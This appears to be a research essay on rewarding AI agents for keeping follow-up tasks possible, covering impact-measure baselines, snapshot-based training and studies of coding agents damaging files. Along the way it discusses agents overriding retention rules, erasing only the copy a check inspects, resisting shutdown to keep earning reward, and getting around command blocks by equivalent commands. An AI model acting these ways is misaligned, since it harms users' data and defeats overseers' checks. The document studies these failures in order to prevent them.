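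Where small disturbances have large consequences, as with the weather, almost any action leads to a state very unlike the reference state. A strong penalty then makes the agent do nothing, and a weak one lets real damage through. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) therefore build on an earlier suggestion by Armstrong and Levinstein and propose instead comparing the probabilities of outcomes, averaged over all the outside disturbances. They knew of no working method that did this.

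Probabilities are easier to estimate than individual histories, but comparing only probabilities would make the two medical treatments look equal. It would also fail to detect the harm done by an agent that stopped the clumsy visitor every time and then broke the vase itself in one run out of ten. Comparing individual histories avoids these errors but requires a causal model.

### Damage that arrives later

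The future-task method runs the baseline from the start of the episode. The earlier methods, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, restarted it at every step, comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues recommended restarting the baseline, and their 2020 paper explains why they changed their minds.

Suppose an agent has to go to a shop. It must open the front door to leave, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside the house. The agent should close the door behind it.

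If the baseline restarts at every step, the agent gets no reward for closing the door before the wind breaks the vase. When the agent opens the door, the program compares that action with doing nothing, predicts that the wind will break the vase, and penalizes the agent. One step later, doing nothing means leaving the door open, so the baseline now includes a broken vase. The earlier penalty stands whether or not the agent then prevents the damage. In a baseline that runs from the start of the episode, the door is still closed and the vase intact, so the agent keeps more follow-up tasks possible by closing the door.

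Krakovna's blog post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) gives a more serious example. A car has to accelerate to start its journey, and then keeps its speed unless the agent brakes. The light ahead is red and a pedestrian is crossing. With a baseline that restarts at every step, running over the pedestrian becomes the default outcome as soon as the car is moving, so the agent has no incentive to brake.

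Restarting the baseline had solved another problem, called offsetting, in which an agent undoes the good it has just done. In the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe a vase moving along a conveyor belt. The vase will fall off the end and break unless the agent lifts it off the belt, which earns a reward. Reaching a state with a broken vase takes a few more steps after the agent saves the vase than in the default world, where the vase breaks. The agent can remove this small difference by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

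| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Open door | Rescued vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting state itself | takes it from the person | closes it | leaves it safe |
| Doing nothing since the start | leaves it alone | closes it | may put it back on the belt |
| Doing nothing instead of the last action | leaves it alone | leaves it open | leaves it safe |

No row is right in all three cases. Krakovna and colleagues choose the second row and correct its fault by changing the reward for the current task. If the agent earns reward in every state where the vase is intact, rather than once for moving it, the agent loses more reward than it gains by breaking the vase afterwards.

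Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no clear finished state to reward. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects. An agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task also has a reason to avoid being switched off. Krakovna's post instead proposes restarting the baseline only when the agent earns a reward for its task, but this works only if such rewards are rare and mark real achievements. *Low impact agency* adds that undoing a change made long ago can harm people who have come to rely on it.

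The agent has an incentive to break the rescued vase because the possible goals include states where the vase is broken. A uniform distribution over all states includes them, but a list of tasks people might want done probably would not.

### What counts as doing nothing?

A reviewer of the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues asked how to choose the baseline. The reviewer wrote that an autonomous car that does nothing never reaches its destination, and that doing nothing could be the worst available policy in many settings.

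Krakovna and colleagues replied that the baseline need not be safe or effective. It represents what happens by default, which for the car is staying in the garage. The agent does not cause the bad things that happen while it does nothing, and the purpose of the baseline is to avoid counting them. The reviewer was satisfied with the response as a whole. But Krakovna and colleagues also write in the paper that choosing a baseline is outside its scope, and that the choice may not be obvious in many settings.

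The reply works less well for a moving car than for a parked one. Lindner and colleagues note that if an agent takes over from a human driver on a highway, doing nothing from the start of the episode leads to a crash. In the formula with the minimum, that crash rules out every follow-up task that needs the car, so the auxiliary reward no longer gives the agent a reason to keep the car intact. An unsafe baseline therefore removes protection from the things the agent has taken responsibility for. The same would apply to an agent that takes over a half-finished database migration.

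### Schedules, expiring keys and colleagues

Other people and programs change a working computer all the time, so an agent could interfere with them in many ways. The cases below come from reasoning about the formula, not from experiments.

Suppose that, in the example where the agent has to free 10 GB of disk space and β is 0.3, a scheduled job will delete the logs before any follow-up task begins. Without a baseline, Plan C (delete the cache and compress the logs) keeps two of the three follow-up tasks possible and earns 0.94 + 0.20 = 1.14. If the agent uses one more command to cancel the scheduled deletion, it earns 0.92 + 0.30 = 1.22. It would therefore override the company's log retention rule, which may exist for legal reasons.

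With a baseline, the logs are gone in the reference run, so the job that needs them adds no reward under any plan. Canceling the scheduled deletion then lowers the total from 1.14 to 1.12. The best choice becomes Plan B, in which the agent deletes the logs itself and earns 1.16. Deleting them early is harmless unless somebody wanted to read them before the scheduled time.

The reference copy needs a running clock because some keys are meant to expire. Suppose a key expires at noon, and the program compares the agent's final state with a snapshot of the machine saved at 11 o'clock. The key still works in the snapshot, so an agent that renews it earns credit for the jobs that use it. If the reference copy instead runs until the same hour as the agent, its key has expired too, and renewing the key earns nothing.

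The problem is harder when a colleague deletes a git branch (a separate line of work). Without a baseline, the agent could gain reward by restoring the branch or by taking away the colleague's permission to delete it. The baseline prevents this only if the colleague also deletes the branch in the reference run, but that run takes place in a copied sandbox with no colleague in it. The trainers could record what people did and replay it in the copy, so that those actions happen in both runs.

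Replaying fails when people respond to the agent. Suppose the colleague deletes the branch because the agent has just merged it into the main version. If the agent does nothing in the reference run, a realistic colleague would keep the branch. The agent would then lose reward for the colleague's sensible decision and have a reason to prevent it.

### When deletion is the task

The baseline removes the penalty only for losses that would have happened without the agent. Suppose a customer asks a company to erase their records, and the company gives the job to an agent. If the agent did nothing, the records would still exist, so every follow-up task that needs them is possible from the reference state. The agent therefore loses credit for each of those tasks if it erases the records. Whether it carries out the request depends on β and on which follow-up tasks the designer included.

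Krakovna and colleagues search for the highest workable β, but this can give too high a value because some tasks set no upper limit on β. On the 10 GB disk, for example, Plan C keeps all three later jobs possible, so the agent completes the task however large β is. A designer who tried only tasks like this might choose 1,000, the highest value tested in the gridworlds. At that setting, an agent that could earn 0.98 for an erasure would refuse if even one follow-up task in a thousand needed the data. The tasks used to choose β therefore have to include some that require permanent deletion.

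Lowering β does not stop an agent from carrying out an erasure incompletely. Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri (2026), in *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten*, explain that erasure under European data protection law has to reach caches, logs, backups and outside processors as well as the main database. Suppose the records are in a database, a log and a backup, and the automatic check covers only the database. Erasing the database copy takes one command and earns 0.98, while erasing all three copies takes three commands and earns 0.94. If a tenth of the follow-up tasks can use the surviving backup, erasing only the database copy earns a further β/10, so raising β makes the problem worse. Removing those follow-up tasks eliminates the extra β/10, but the 0.04 difference disappears only if the check on the current task covers every copy.

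Organizations already make similar mistakes without such an agent. Sun and colleagues studied 205 enforcement decisions from the law's first five years and found 17 cases in which an organization falsely reported that it had erased someone's data. Europe's data protection board reviewed replies from 764 organizations and reported that some used ineffective anonymization instead of deleting data (EDPB, 2026). Poorly anonymized records keep more follow-up tasks possible than deleted ones, so a future-task reward could push an agent toward the same shortcut.

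A designer could also use the law to choose which follow-up tasks to admit. The law lets an organization keep data it needs for a legal claim or must keep under another law. In a Danish case that Sun and colleagues describe, betting law required a company to keep a customer's records for five years. A designer could admit follow-up tasks such as answering a court or an auditor and leave out tasks such as sending advertisements to the former customer. The reward would then discourage the agent from erasing records the company must keep, but not from erasing the rest.

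Even people find exemptions difficult, and 78 of the 205 decisions involved mistakes about them. But Sun and colleagues found no case in which a regulator punished an organization for granting a request it should have refused, and they advise organizations to lean toward erasing when in doubt. An agent with a future-task reward would lean toward keeping the data.

A company that encrypts each customer's data can erase it by destroying the key, which makes every copy unreadable. *Forget the Lineage* (2026), which applies this technique to the memories of language-model agents, notes that it works even on backups that the operator cannot rewrite. An agent that had learned never to delete keys could not do this job, although the habit would be good in most other circumstances.

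A leaked key is an easier case, provided the designer describes the follow-up task well. Suppose the deployment key from the disk example has leaked and the agent has to revoke it. With β at 0.3, revoking the key takes one command and earns 0.98 + 0.20 = 1.18. The second term is 0.20 rather than 0.30 because nobody can publish new software afterwards. If the agent uses a second command to issue the publishers a new key, it earns 0.96 + 0.30 = 1.26, so the reward favors what a good administrator would do. But if the follow-up task is to publish with the old key, issuing a new one doesn't raise the future-task reward, and the agent would earn more by leaving the leaked key active if β were above 2.94.

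## How can the reward be built for an agent that works on a computer?

A program can calculate how many steps away each goal is in a gridworld, but not on a Linux machine, which has far too many possible states. The practical substitute is to attempt the follow-up tasks and count how many succeed.

No published training run appears to reward a language-model agent based on whether follow-up tasks still succeed in the environment it leaves behind. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied these agents' side effects in evaluation rather than in training. But the parts needed for such a run exist. Trainers could run real tasks one after another on the same machine, or copy the machine after the current task and try hypothetical follow-up tasks in the copies.

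### Real tasks in sequence

The simplest design doesn't reset the machine between tasks. For example, the agent frees 10 GB of disk space, then restores the database, then publishes a new version of the software, all on the same machine, and the trainers add up the rewards from the three tasks.

Two projects have trained agents on chains of tasks in which later results affect the reward for earlier actions. In *SkillRise* (2026), Lu, Yao and colleagues had a small language model solve three related tasks in a row, in text simulations of housework, online shopping and science experiments. After each of the first two tasks, the model rewrote a document of advice for the next one. Actions that solved a task earned that task's reward, while actions that wrote the document earned the rewards of later tasks, multiplied by 0.6 for the next task and 0.36 for the one after. The model succeeded on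 85.9% of new housework tasks, 84.4% of new shopping tasks and 54.6% of new science tasks, compared with 83.6%, 77.3% and 46.1% for the strongest rival method.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) used chains of two tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps that an agent controls by writing code. The agent earned a bonus of 1 on the first task if it succeeded at both tasks and, in the second, used a function it had saved during the first.

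Reward from a later task can therefore teach a model to do something useful in an earlier one. But in both projects the agent passes on a document or a library of functions that it wrote on purpose. Neither reward depends on whether the agent also left its surroundings intact.

To protect the surroundings, the actions that solve task i would have to earn

Gᵢ = rᵢ + β(γ·rᵢ₊₁ + γ²·rᵢ₊₂ + …)

where rᵢ is the reward for task i and γ is now a discount from one task to the next. Lu and colleagues' rule for solving actions is this formula with β at 0. Under that rule an agent would lose nothing by deleting a backup on the way to a solution, even on a disk that nobody reset.

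Suppose β is 1 and γ is 0.6. If the later tasks are to restore the database and then publish the software, Plan C (delete the cache and compress the logs) earns 0.94 + 0.6 + 0.36 = 1.90, while Plan A (delete the backup) earns 0.98 + 0 + 0.36 = 1.34. If the later tasks are to trace a fault in the logs and then publish, neither needs the backup, so Plan A earns 1.94 and Plan C earns 1.90. Each chain contains only one sequence of later tasks, so the agent has to go through many chains before Plan C has the higher average reward.

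A sequence also makes the later tasks harder to learn from, because training compares each attempt with the average of its group. Suppose four of eight attempts delete the backup during the first task. Those four get 0 for the restoration whatever they do next, and if the other four succeed, the average is 0.5. Training then discourages everything those four did during the second task, including any sensible report that the backup was missing. Wang and colleagues point out a mild form of this problem in their own setup, where the second attempts in a group start with different libraries.

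The last task in the chain has no successor, so destroying things during it doesn't lower the agent's reward. Trainers could end the chain at random so that the agent can't know which task is last. Despite these difficulties, a chain needs no snapshots, and every run in it trains the agent to do a task.

### A snapshot and several hypothetical follow-ups

The alternative is to save the machine's state when the current task ends, then have the agent attempt several possible future tasks, each starting from that saved state. A full training step would go as follows.

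1. The trainers prepare a machine with things worth keeping on it, such as the backup, the logs and the deployment key. They check that every follow-up task on their list is possible there, save a snapshot, and start a group of eight attempts at the current task from it.
2. The agent works on the current task in each attempt, and an automatic check scores the result.
3. As soon as an attempt ends, the program takes a snapshot of the machine.
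4. Once all the attempts are over, the program draws K follow-up tasks from the list. It uses the same K tasks for the whole group, so that no attempt gets an easier set. (How to write the list is a separate problem, but *State2State* (2026) already turns states that an agent has reached into goals with automatic checks.)
5. The program opens a fresh copy of the end state for each follow-up task, runs the task there, and scores it 1 or 0. It does the same from a reference state, which is the starting snapshot after the default course of events has run for as long as the attempt took.
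6. The program drops the follow-up tasks that can't be done from the reference state, averages the agent's scores on the rest, multiplies the average by β, and adds it to the score for the current task.
7. The program compares this total with the group's average and uses the difference to train the actions of the current task only. It then deletes the copies.

Krakovna and colleagues also sample follow-up tasks before the current task ends, but those earlier samples have no weight if the trainers do not discount rewards within a task (γ = 1).

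Step 6 differs from the published rule, which rewards a follow-up task only if the runs from both the agent's end state and the reference state reach the goal. When success depends partly on luck, that rule gives the agent an incentive to make the task foolproof from its own end state, as in the case of the clumsy visitor and the vase. Subtracting the reference score wouldn't remove this incentive, because subtracting the same number from all eight attempts leaves the differences between them unchanged. It is safer to measure each task's success rate from the reference state over many runs, and to use that rate only to decide which tasks count.

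In Wang and colleagues' chains, the agent gets the bonus only if the first task succeeds. Adding this condition to step 6 would solve the problem of setting β too high. If the current task is to erase the logs, an agent that refuses would earn nothing, while one that erases them would earn 0.98 plus β times 2/3, so no value of β could make refusing worthwhile. However, destruction would no longer reduce the agent's reward in failed attempts, and an agent that cannot see how to finish its task may be especially likely to try something drastic.

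### The nearest experiment with saved states

In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026), Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes trained a model on several futures from one restored state. Their agent spends 90 simulated days buying fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler. If it delivers too little to a customer, that customer orders less in the following weeks.

For training, the program restored the business to a morning between day 60 and day 85 of an earlier run by another model. The open model Qwen3.8-27B then continued from that morning four times. Each continuation received a reward of 1 if it ended with more profit than the earlier run, and 0 otherwise. The profit figure includes a deduction for the estimated orders that the business will lose over the next 28 days because of short deliveries. This deduction serves as a future-task reward, but it uses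 an accounting formula instead of follow-up tasks.

Bansal and colleagues trained the model for only four updates, then tested it on a business they had kept out of training. The trained model canceled its protection against short deliveries 1.0 times per quarter, compared with 5.8 before training, and quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three in twelve to one in twelve. Average profit rose by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the gain could be luck.

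In 8 of Bansal and colleagues' 16 groups, all four continuations won or all four lost, so the model learned nothing from comparisons within those groups. A future-task reward would have the same problem if the follow-up tasks nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. Bansal and colleagues also tried scoring each continuation in dollars, with a crash counting as a loss of $65,000. One crash then made even poor continuations in its group look excellent, and the share of continuations that finished fell from 100% to 69%. Scoring each follow-up task between 0 and 1 keeps one broken copy from distorting its group like this.

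### Finding the action that did the damage

Step 7 gives the same total to every action in the attempt, so training discourages fifty harmless commands along with the one that deleted the backup. Over many attempts, the effect on the harmless commands averages out, because they also appear in attempts that kept the backup.

Snapshots could make the program more precise. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that run several continuations from intermediate states to work out how much each step contributed. Its own method saves computation by picking one suspicious stretch of the run and testing only its two ends.

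A destroyed file is easier to trace to the action that caused it than most mistakes are. If the program saved a snapshot after each of 64 actions, a script that checks for the backup could find the deletion in six tests by halving the range each time. This assumes that the backup is not restored after it is deleted.

### Who should do the follow-up tasks?

The agent being trained could do the follow-up tasks itself. It is available, and the same model may well get the next job on a real machine. But this also rewards the agent for helping its successor in ways unrelated to preservation. Suppose there are three follow-up tasks, each of which succeeds 80% of the time on an intact disk, and one of them needs a backup. If the agent deletes the backup, the average success rate falls from 80% to 53%. If it also leaves notes that make the other two tasks certain to succeed, the average rises to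 67%, so the reward reflects only half the damage. The agent would still score higher by keeping the backup and leaving the notes, but part of its reward would be for writing notes, possibly in a shorthand that only the same model can use.

If the second agent is fixed and does not learn during training, the two agents can't develop a shorthand together. *CODESKILL* (2026) uses a fixed agent for a related purpose. It trains a model to write advice and rewards it by comparing how well a frozen coding agent performs with and without that advice. A fixed second agent can accidentally reward the first for suiting its habits. If it never looks in a certain folder, the first agent gets no reward for protecting the files there. A very capable second agent may rebuild a missing settings file well enough to pass the check, so deleting the file doesn't lower the first agent's reward. *CODESKILL* warns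 of a similar ambiguity, since the coding agent may succeed without following the advice.

A script takes the fewest resources. Naagarajan and Streif used one in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) to find when a failing run could no longer succeed. After each step, they applied a known solution and checked whether it still reached the goal. In simulated customer service, only 66 of 596 failures contained a step that put the goal out of reach. In most of the others, the agent had given up.

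In software repair, the measured success rate depended heavily on how success was defined. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 198 runs of a coding agent and applied a reference patch to the code each run left. The patch succeeded in 7.6% of the runs when the patched program had to pass its tests, and in 47.6% when the patch only had to apply to the changed files. Neither figure measures how often a programmer could still have fixed the fault, since the patch can fail merely because the agent rewrote the same lines in another way.

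A scripted follow-up task rewards the agent for leaving things where the script looks for them. If the agent moves a backup to a better folder and records the new location, a script that looks only in the old folder will report the backup as lost. The designer can reduce this problem by writing scripts that search for what they need, as a person would.

The tests in *SWE-Master* that check whether existing code still works are already a kind of scripted follow-up, because a later user needs the program to keep doing what it did before. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) also sets the whole reward to zero if one such test fails, while *WEAVE* (2026) only subtracts a penalty.

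### What should the agent know?

If the trainers name the follow-up tasks in advance, the agent can protect what those tasks use and ignore everything else. It could also do the tasks early, such as by restoring the database immediately and then deleting the backup. If the trainers just say that somebody will use the machine later, the agent may learn to be careful only when it sees that statement, which real requests seldom include.

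Telling the agent nothing about the follow-up tasks, and drawing them after the attempt, comes closest to ordinary use. The agent must still be able to find out that something matters from a file's name, its contents or the company's documentation. Otherwise it loses reward through bad luck. The coding tasks in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* are similar in that the agent reads what must not change but never sees the tests for the behavior it has to add.

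### How noisy is the reward?

Follow-up tasks sometimes fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the disk. If an intact machine gives a success rate p of 80%, the average of K runs has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/K) = √(0.8 × 0.2/4) = 0.2

when K is 4. Scores of 0.6 and 1.0 are then both unremarkable for a disk with nothing wrong. Deleting the backup lowers the expected average by 0.27, from 0.80 to 0.53, and the difference between an intact disk and a damaged one has a standard error of about 0.32.

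The table compares an intact disk with one where the agent has deleted the backup. The last column gives the number of runs for a group of eight attempts, excluding the reference runs.

| Follow-up tasks per attempt | Standard error, intact disk | Chance that the damaged disk scores as well or better | Total agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, by an agent | 0.20 | 32% | 40 |
| 16, by an agent | 0.10 | about 7% | 136 |
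| 64, by an agent | 0.05 | under 0.1% | 520 |
| 3, by reliable scripts | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. The problem gets worse with a longer list of follow-up tasks. If one follow-up task in ten needs the backup, deleting it lowers the expected average by only 0.08. With K at 4, the intact disk scores higher 44% of the time, the damaged disk 24% of the time, and they tie the other 32%.

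This noise is unbiased, so training can average it out, but slowly. With β at 0.3 and an 80% success rate, Plan C has an expected total of 0.94 + 0.24 = 1.18 and Plan A has 0.98 + 0.16 = 1.14. The careful plan's advantage is therefore 0.04, while the noise in a single comparison at K = 4 is about 0.10, so about 23 comparisons are needed before the advantage is twice its standard error. The smallest β that protects the backup also rises, from 0.12 to 0.15, when the agent is unreliable, because an option that succeeds only 80% of the time is worth less.

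Scripts remove most of this noise. Three scripts can try all three jobs after every attempt, so a missing backup lowers the average by exactly a third. Trainers could use scripts for whatever they can test fairly, and run an agent on a small sample of the same states to catch scripts that report a moved file as lost.

### What does it cost?

If each follow-up task takes as long as the current task, running four after each attempt multiplies the number of runs by five. A group of eight attempts then needs 40 runs, plus four reference runs if all eight attempts can share them, for a total of 44. Lu and colleagues used 384 task runs for each update of their model. That is enough for 48 groups of eight ordinary attempts, or for eight groups with follow-up tasks.

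Copying the machine takes only a small part of the time needed to compute the reward. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox that records only what has changed since the last snapshot. It saves a state in about 11 milliseconds, while the model is producing its next action, and restores one in about 2. It can start up to 64 runs from one saved state, taking 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds for each. Two other sandboxes measured in the paper took 0.4 to 1.1 seconds to save or restore a state.

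Larger programs are slower to copy. Chip-design software, for example, can hold tens of gigabytes in memory. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cut the time to clone a session of such software from 86.5 seconds to about one second by letting the copies share all the memory that neither has changed. It needs no administrator rights and runs on ordinary laptops, so people training a small model could use it too.

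### What does a snapshot miss?

Saving a machine's full state requires more than copying its files. *CREDO* (2026) defines a complete restorable state as one that includes the environment, the history shown to the model, the state of the random number generator, the clock and the remaining action budget. Dong and colleagues explain that if a sandbox rolls back only the files, a program that is still running may hold in memory the contents of files that no longer exist.

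For a future-task reward, the follow-up task should usually begin without the earlier agent's context, since a colleague who uses the machine next week will have only what is on it. A system such as *AgentRewind* (2026) does restore that context together with the environment, because the same agent will try again.

Where a simulator can't save its state, trainers can reset it and repeat the recorded actions. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) does this in two text simulations and notes that it requires the same actions to always have the same results. Graphical desktops may not meet that requirement. In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), repeated actions sometimes diverged from the saved run because windows responded at different speeds, and the program retried up to three times. Full snapshots don't preserve everything either. The method in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) closes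 open network connections when it restores a machine, and does not guarantee that a copy will behave identically if outside services are involved.

Those outside services are the largest gap. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three conditions for undoing an action exactly. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A snapshot meets the first condition and, inside a sandbox, the second, but it cannot meet the third once a customer has received an email from the agent.

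Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can call into five classes by severity. The most severe class, which includes any delivery of content to outsiders, contains 115 tools, more than half of the 203 they placed above the lowest class. The ratings are drafts, and when one of the two authors reviewed 148 of them with help from an AI system, only 75 stayed the same. But even a rough count suggests that many of the tools agents use to change things have effects outside any snapshot. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), payments and sent messages often cannot literally be undone.

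Copying the snapshot can multiply an agent's effects on the outside world. If a follow-up task is to send customers a notice, eight attempts with four such tasks each would send 32 notices. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same hazard in recovery systems, where an agent restored to an earlier state may repeat an action that has already taken effect outside the system. The trainers therefore have to replace the mail server, the bank and the cloud provider with simulated versions inside the snapshot.

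A simulated service protects only what its designer thought to simulate. Suppose the agent carries out Plan C and also emails the deployment key to a stranger. The key is still on the disk and all three jobs still succeed, so the agent earns the full 1.24. To penalize the leak, someone has to add a check on the simulated outbox, which is again a rule about one kind of harm.

### Holding changes back until someone has seen them

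Snapshots can also protect files without training the agent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing file access. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was unrecoverable. Where the agent's reaction was known, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had happened.

One remedy is YoloFS, a filesystem that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It also takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent which files that command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot, but only the user can make the changes permanent.

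Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command had a hidden destructive effect. For example, a code checker deleted source files, and a cleanup script removed the documentation. In the hardest tasks the command was a compiled program, so the agent could not simply read the code to see what it would do. Without YoloFS, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and undid it on its own in 8 tasks, although nobody had told it to look for damage. In the remaining 3 it accepted the changes, but the user could still reject them.

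The model was the same in both conditions, so most of these failures came from not seeing what a command had done. A future-task reward alone would correct this slowly, because it would lower the agent's score for running a harmful program without identifying which command caused the damage. The agent would also have to discover for itself that checking the disk afterwards helps. An agent trained inside a filesystem like YoloFS would have both a list of the changes and a way to reverse them.

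The reward would help more in the 3 tasks where the agent saw the changes and judged them normal. One script copied a program's source code to a staging folder, then deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion but took it for part of the deployment. Two other scripts overwrote settings files, and the agent considered the new contents reasonable. A follow-up task that needed the original source folder or the old settings would fail, which would give the agent a reason to undo the changes.

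For cases like the deleted folder, *RLVP* offers a signal that takes less compute because it needs no follow-up runs. It runs real shell commands in a container and immediately penalizes destructive ones, such as recursive deletion or dropping a database. Harmful actions were about a sixth as common as under training on outcomes alone, though the small model in that test rarely solved its tasks either way. However, Zhong and colleagues collected many reports of agents getting around a block on one command by using another with the same effect, such as a line of Python that removes a file. A follow-up task that needs the file fails no matter how the file was removed.

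YoloFS covers only files, so it could not have held back the PocketOS deletion, which was a request to a cloud provider. A trainer could include that kind of loss by simulating the provider inside the snapshot, giving it a storage volume that the agent can delete, and adding a later task that needs the volume.

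## Do agents damage their own later work?

Several benchmarks now give a coding agent a series of tasks without resetting the code in between. Success usually falls as the series goes on, which may be because the agent damaged something it needed, because the later tasks are harder, or because the agent lost track of what it did earlier. Testing whether the state it left behind is responsible requires running the same later task from a different starting state while keeping the agent's memory the same.

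### One task, two histories

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They built a benchmark, SWE-Maintain, from the histories of 50 real Python projects. Each of its 100 episodes consists of three changes, such as bug fixes or new features, that a project's developers made in that order. For each change, the agent gets a short written request and never sees the tests that will score its work.

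The agent attempts each of the two later tasks twice, once starting from the code produced by the developers' earlier changes and once from the code produced by its own. Everything else is the same, including the request, the model, the tests and the limits on the run. Every run is a fresh session, so the agent remembers nothing from the earlier tasks.

Before accepting an episode, Pan and colleagues replayed the developers' changes in order and checked at each step that the tests for every earlier change still passed. They dropped a test only where a later change had deliberately made it obsolete. So if an earlier test fails in an agent's run, the cause is something the agent did or failed to do.

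The experiment covered five coding systems with two models each, for a total of 1,996 pairs of runs. Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code, and they did worse in all ten combinations of system and model. On the first task of each episode, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the 5.6-point gap. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

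The gap widened to 14.0 points when success also required the tests for all earlier tasks to pass. The best combination completed all three tasks by this standard in only 24% of its episodes. The table's two success rates use this stricter standard, and its last column gives the difference on the new task alone.

| Code the agent left behind | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code | Difference on new task alone |
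|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

In about two-thirds of the pairs, the agent's code already failed earlier tests before the later task began. The 1.9% in that row partly reflects the scoring, which counts these inherited failures against the agent even though it wasn't asked to repair them. But agents also solved the new task itself less often in these cases.

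When the inherited code passed all earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. Pan and colleagues also removed 10 tasks that the agent's earlier changes had already solved and 18 that they could not check. On the remaining 619, agents did 2.7 points better when they started from their own code, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to +6.1. The tasks in this group are easier than average because it includes only agents that did well on earlier tasks, but each comparison uses the same tasks on both sides.

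### The developers' code as a baseline

The developers' code plays the part of the reference state in a future-task reward. Let Y^A be 1 if the agent succeeds from its own code and 0 if it fails, and let Y^D be the same for the run from the developers' code. Pan and colleagues estimate

Δ = E[Y^A − Y^D]

A task that is too hard from both starting points contributes nothing to Δ, just as the baseline in a future-task reward cancels out a task that was impossible anyway.

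The published baseline takes the minimum of the two values, so it counts losses and ignores gains. In SWE-Maintain, 346 tasks succeeded only from the developers' code and 66 only from the agent's, a net loss of 14.0%. Counting only the losses would give 17.3%. Some of those losses are due to chance, because each task was run only once from each version of the code. Among the 619 tasks where the agent's code caused no disadvantage on average, the two runs had different outcomes 89 times (14%). A reward based on a single pair of runs would therefore often penalize an agent whose code did no harm.

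A bigger difference is that the usual baseline represents an agent that does nothing, whereas these developers had completed the earlier tasks correctly. An agent that changed nothing on the first task would damage nothing, but it would still do badly in this comparison, because 145 of the 200 later tasks extend, modify or depend on behavior introduced earlier in the episode. Δ therefore measures how much worse the agent's code is than the developers' as a starting point, which includes the effects of work the agent never did as well as work it destroyed.

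### Destroyed or never built?

A job that restores a database fails if an agent has deleted the backup or if nobody ever made one. Only the deletion is a side effect, and only it lowers the future-task reward when the baseline is doing nothing.

Pan and colleagues do not separate these two cases. They sort the inherited failures by what went wrong when the tests ran:

- In 28%, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task.
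- In 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results.
- In 26%, a name or attribute was missing, or a function took different inputs from those the test supplied.
- The recorded output left the remaining 9% unclassified.

An agent that made no valid change cannot have destroyed anything in that task. The other failures may or may not involve destruction, since the agent could have deleted a missing function or never written it.

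Their figures allow two rough estimates. At the start of the second task, the agent's code fails earlier tests only if the agent failed the first task. Agents passed the first task about 43% of the time, so roughly 570 of the 1,349 cases with inherited failures came from failing the first task. In most of these, the agent probably just failed to add what was requested.

The runs that start from the developers' code give an estimate of destruction, because every earlier test passes at the start. Averaged over the ten combinations, agents passed the new task's tests in 45.6% of runs, but passed both the new and the earlier tests in only 33.6%. In the remaining 12.0% of runs, the agent completed the new task but broke something that had worked before. That is about a quarter of the tasks agents solved, and failed attempts may have broken more. Agents therefore often damage existing work, although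 this figure comes from only one side of the paired comparison.

Broken code also differs from a deleted backup because programmers can usually repair it or recover an older version. It makes later work slower and less likely to succeed, but seldom makes it impossible. The low repair rate in SWE-Maintain is only weak evidence that the damage was hard to undo, because the agents couldn't see the failing tests and weren't told to look for them.

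Both cases that Pan and colleagues describe in detail involve missing or faulty work. In one, an agent had to make a scheduling library run under Python 3, which no longer has the *xrange* function. The developers defined a replacement for the whole module, while the agent changed only the places that the current task used. The agent's version passed the tests for the first two tasks, but code that the developers added later relied on their replacement, so 8 of the 10 tests for the third task failed. In the other case, an agent split text into lines in a way that lost the line endings, then copied the mistake into its next change.

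A third run would start the later task from the original code, without doing the earlier tasks first. This would distinguish destroyed work from work that was never done.

| Later task from original code | From agent's code | From developers' code | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| succeeds | fails | succeeds | the agent destroyed something |
| fails | fails | succeeds | the agent never built something |
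| succeeds | fails | fails | the earlier task required the loss |

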